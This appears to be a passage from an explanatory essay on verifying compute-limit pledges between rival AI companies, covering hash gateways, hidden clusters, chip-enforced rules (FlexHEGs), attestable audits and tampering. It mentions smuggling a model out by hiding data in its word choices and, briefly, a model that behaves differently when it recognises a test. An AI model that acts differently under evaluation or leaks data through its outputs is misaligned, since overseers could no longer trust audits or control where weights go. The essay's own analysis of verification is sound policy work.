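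Researchers have tested parts of this process on small models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded every update of a model in a signed chain of hashes and replayed some of the updates at random. They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights). In the reference run, on a model of about 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They wanted to make machine-learning research easier to trust, but the method would also suit a pledge like Alder's. Their fast version relies on a disguised program that the trainer supposedly cannot copy or alter, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would try hard to do both.

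*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so Alder could confirm that Birch receives only hashes. Alder would later have to produce the data behind any hash that Birch challenged.

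The gateway would make a model from a hidden training run hard to take out of the building, but it would not stop the run itself. The largest remaining gap is in the answers the company sends to customers. A language model's choice of words is partly random, so Alder could hide a little data in it, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a company with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues think that making models' outputs exactly repeatable could close most of this gap. They have simulated part of the gateway in software but have not yet built it.

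### Chips that nobody declared

All of these checks begin with Alder's own list. If 30,000 chips in another building are missing from it, an inspector could check all 3 million declared chips and find nothing wrong.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. Suppose Alder gains $400 million by cheating and loses $1 billion if caught. With a 95% chance of detection at its declared sites, it would lose $550 million on average by cheating there. If a hidden site had only a 30% chance of discovery, Alder would build one and gain $100 million on average.

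Satellites can find large sites that nobody has tried to conceal. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

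Alder's 30-megawatt site would probably be visible if Alder did not disguise it. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that would include Alder's. They also estimate that there are on the order of a million AI chips with no known owner, enough for more than 30 clusters the size of Alder's. Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a cheat could build up a supply from the same source.

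Alder could also divide the run among six sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing less than 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. For chips already sold, inspectors would depend on sales records, intelligence and informants.

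### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, based their report on published work and 18 expert interviews. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would include Alder's run.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A chip's own log that contradicts the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
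| Network taps between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Some versions could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computing than the declared work explains | Could be added to existing chips; needs new sensors and a trusted cluster to repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about, including a hidden site | Could start soon |
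| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Simple, and arms control offers precedents |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and orders | Already exists, but outsiders can't easily check its claims |

They expect a determined state could get around the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how much assurance.

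If each of the six layers independently had a 30% chance of exposing Alder's run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%. For the three that rely on people, which need no new technology, the chance would be 66%, still well above Alder's threshold of 40%. But these three are probably not fully independent. A small and loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and its members would be careful around spies as well.

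Scher and Thiergart largely agree with Baker and colleagues about the technology. They think most of the methods they discuss need years of research, but they are more hopeful about what governments could do without these methods. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, and greater access can often make up for missing technology. This requires governments to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Baker and colleagues put more weight on methods that keep models and data confidential. Governments would accept these more readily but might have to wait for them.

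In one of the methods Scher and Thiergart favour, inspectors would limit how fast data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer customers' questions, since text contains little data, but it couldn't easily join other groups in a training run, where chips constantly exchange updates to the model. This method needs neither secure chips nor access to a company's code.

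For example, 128 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of packaging per token, need to send about 51 megabytes a second. Sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, about 2 terabytes, would take almost 11 hours at that speed. The groups could exchange updates only about 210 times in 96 days, while large training runs normally exchange them many thousands of times. However, researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so inspectors would probably have to keep tightening the limit until it interfered with ordinary business.

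### Rules built into the chips

These methods let Birch find out that Alder has broken its pledge, but they don't stop Alder from breaking it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are designed to detect violations and prevent them. The proposal adds two parts to an AI chip or group of chips. A guarantee processor, a small, simple computer with a published design, sits between the chip and the outside world and reads the data and instructions that pass through. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering.

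The processor proves what it has recorded through hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. When the chip starts up, it hashes its software and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For Alder's pledge, the guarantee processors would count their chips' operations, combine the totals and sign a statement that the run stayed below 10^26. Birch wouldn't learn the exact total or anything about the model.

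Simpler versions of this technology are already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data safe even from the chip's owner. In principle, it could attest that a training run stayed under a limit. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The protected area also can't stop an owner from running other software without the checks.

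The enclosure must do more when the promise concerns the future. To check what Alder did last month, Birch needs only a seal that shows whether anyone has broken it. But if Alder openly abandoned the pledge, it could break the seals, remove the processors and start its run. To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the chip when someone forces it open, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

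With such an enclosure, Alder could lock in a rule that it cannot revoke. For example, it could install firmware (the chip's built-in software) that blocks any run above 10^26 operations for 12 months and accepts changes only if both Alder and Birch have signed them. The chips could also need an update every three months, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests, and stop working without it. If Alder refused the updates in order to keep an old version with a known flaw, its chips would soon stop working.

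This addresses the weakness of promises such as Anthropic's old commitment to pause, which the company could rewrite on its own. In the earlier example, Alder openly dropped its promise because that would cost it $150 million, while keeping the promise would cost $300 million. If its chips enforced the promise, Alder would have to buy 30,000 other chips for $900 million to break it, so keeping it would be cheaper. The 12-month limit makes the promise easier to agree to, because a mistaken rule would expire.

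### Two rivals with matching rules

Neither company wants to lock its chips first, because the other might then refuse. FlexHEGs could make the two promises take effect together:

1. Alder installs a rule that limits its runs for 12 months, but only once Birch's chips attest that they have the same rule.
2. Birch installs the mirror image of that rule.
3. The chips exchange signed statements, and both limits begin.
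4. The chips exchange new statements regularly. If Birch's stop arriving, Alder's limit ends after a grace period, and the reverse.

With a one-day grace period, a power cut at Birch could end the agreement. But with a 30-day period, if Birch has found a way to disable its limit, it could complete almost a third of a 96-day run before Alder was free to respond.

The bigger danger is that Birch could train its model on 30,000 ordinary chips in another building. Its declared chips would keep sending true statements, and Alder would still be bound by the agreement while Birch pulled ahead. Alder would need a clause that released it if inspectors, or another body both companies trusted, found such a site. So even with perfect hardware, the agreement would depend on the search for undeclared chips.

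*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* applies a simple game-theoretic model to agreements of this kind between states. An agreement should hold if others would notice cheating soon enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The states must also believe that racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth roughly 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01 times as much as keeping the agreement. The limits therefore seem close to the point where an agreement stops being stable, and a government more confident of winning, or less afraid of catastrophe, would be tempted to cheat.

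### Audits that keep both sides' secrets

Checking a limit on operations shows how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Finding that out requires testing the model. Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and evaluators worry that developers who see a test will train models to pass it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype that lets each side keep its secrets from the other.

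The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its test, and both send them to a trusted execution environment, where the test runs hidden from both parties. The hardware then signs and publishes a statement that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. Customers can later ask for proof that the model they are using is the one that received the score, so a developer can't submit a safe model for testing and then sell a different one.

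Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had to compress to fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| | Compressed model in the secure environment | Uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
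| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The audit worked, but it cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU and was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU in the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary test, but such hardware did not yet support models that need several GPUs, as frontier models do.

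Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, in this case Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. The signature proves only that the model earned the score, so the audit will certify a misleading result if the test is poor or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Tampering

Every signed statement depends on a key that the chip's owner must not be able to read, even though the owner keeps the chip in its own building. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements. For example, inspectors could check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, because no answer can travel faster than light. But a chip in the declared building could answer with a key taken from another chip that Alder had moved elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026)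 proposes recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities instead. The method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Tamper-resistant enclosures have protected bank and government encryption devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest American security rating, and no public report that anyone had broken into them. But AI chips give off much more heat than those devices, and nobody knows how well the four products would withstand attacks by a government's laboratories. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that leading firms expect protection against government attackers to take 18 months to four years to develop. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each chip to make attacks harder. Ten thousand of these circuits would use at most 400 million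 transistors, about 0.5% of the number in an H100.

A manufacturer could also build weak chips on purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking one finished device in 1,000 at random and examining it thoroughly. These checks would catch a batch of 1,000 doctored devices 63% of the time, and would almost certainly catch the 30,000 that Alder needs. They offer little protection against theft, since a spy might need only one doctored device to copy a valuable model.

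### Who controls the rules

A system that can stop Alder's chips when Alder breaks the pledge can also stop them for other reasons. If Birch has to sign every update, it could shut down Alder's business after three months by refusing. A government that controlled the licences could do the same to a company that criticised it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes several defences, including requiring several major states to approve any rule and permanently guaranteeing some uses of the chips. Alder and Birch could similarly agree that their chips would keep the existing rules if they couldn't agree on an update. Or the chips could report what they do without enforcing anything, so nobody would have the power to switch them off. Reporting alone would suit companies that trust each other to respond sensibly to a breach. But it gives up the main advantage of FlexHEGs,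 since nothing would stop Alder from openly abandoning its pledge.

Rivals also have to trust the processor itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile groups of countries could each build one processor for the same device, which would lock if the two gave different results. Neither side could then use a secret flaw in its own processor to cheat, though one faulty processor could stop the other side's chips. The second processor might raise the added cost from about 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, which would be small compared with the losses from a race.

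### Chips already in use

None of the 20 million existing frontier chips has a full FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. The network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre is a good candidate, because operators can replace it and training data already passes through it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years. A prototype that measures power use exists, but in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-resistant AI chip as a project for researchers to take up.

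Until better hardware is available, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any AI chips that inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This would work with today's technology, but the owners would lose the use of equipment worth billions of dollars. Companies would be very unlikely to volunteer, so the plan is realistic only if governments become much more worried than they are now.

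### A limit that goes out of date

As training methods improve, models need less computing to reach the same ability. If the requirement halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take a quarter as many in two years. Alder could then train it on 7,500 chips in 96 days and stay within its pledge, even if it is the kind of dangerous model the pledge was meant to prevent.

The two companies could lower the limit each year, but a lower limit is harder to enforce. The draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 operations, which 300 chips could reach in 96 days. Those chips would draw about 0.3 megawatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under a lower limit, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones.

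The pledge should also count all the computing that went into a model, including the computing used for any earlier models it was built from. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, so a pledge that counted only pretraining would not have covered it. If the limit applied to each run separately, Alder could stay under it by training a model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations, with the second starting from the weights the first produced. An inspector could check for this by following the hashes from one run back to the one before it, provided Alder had declared both.
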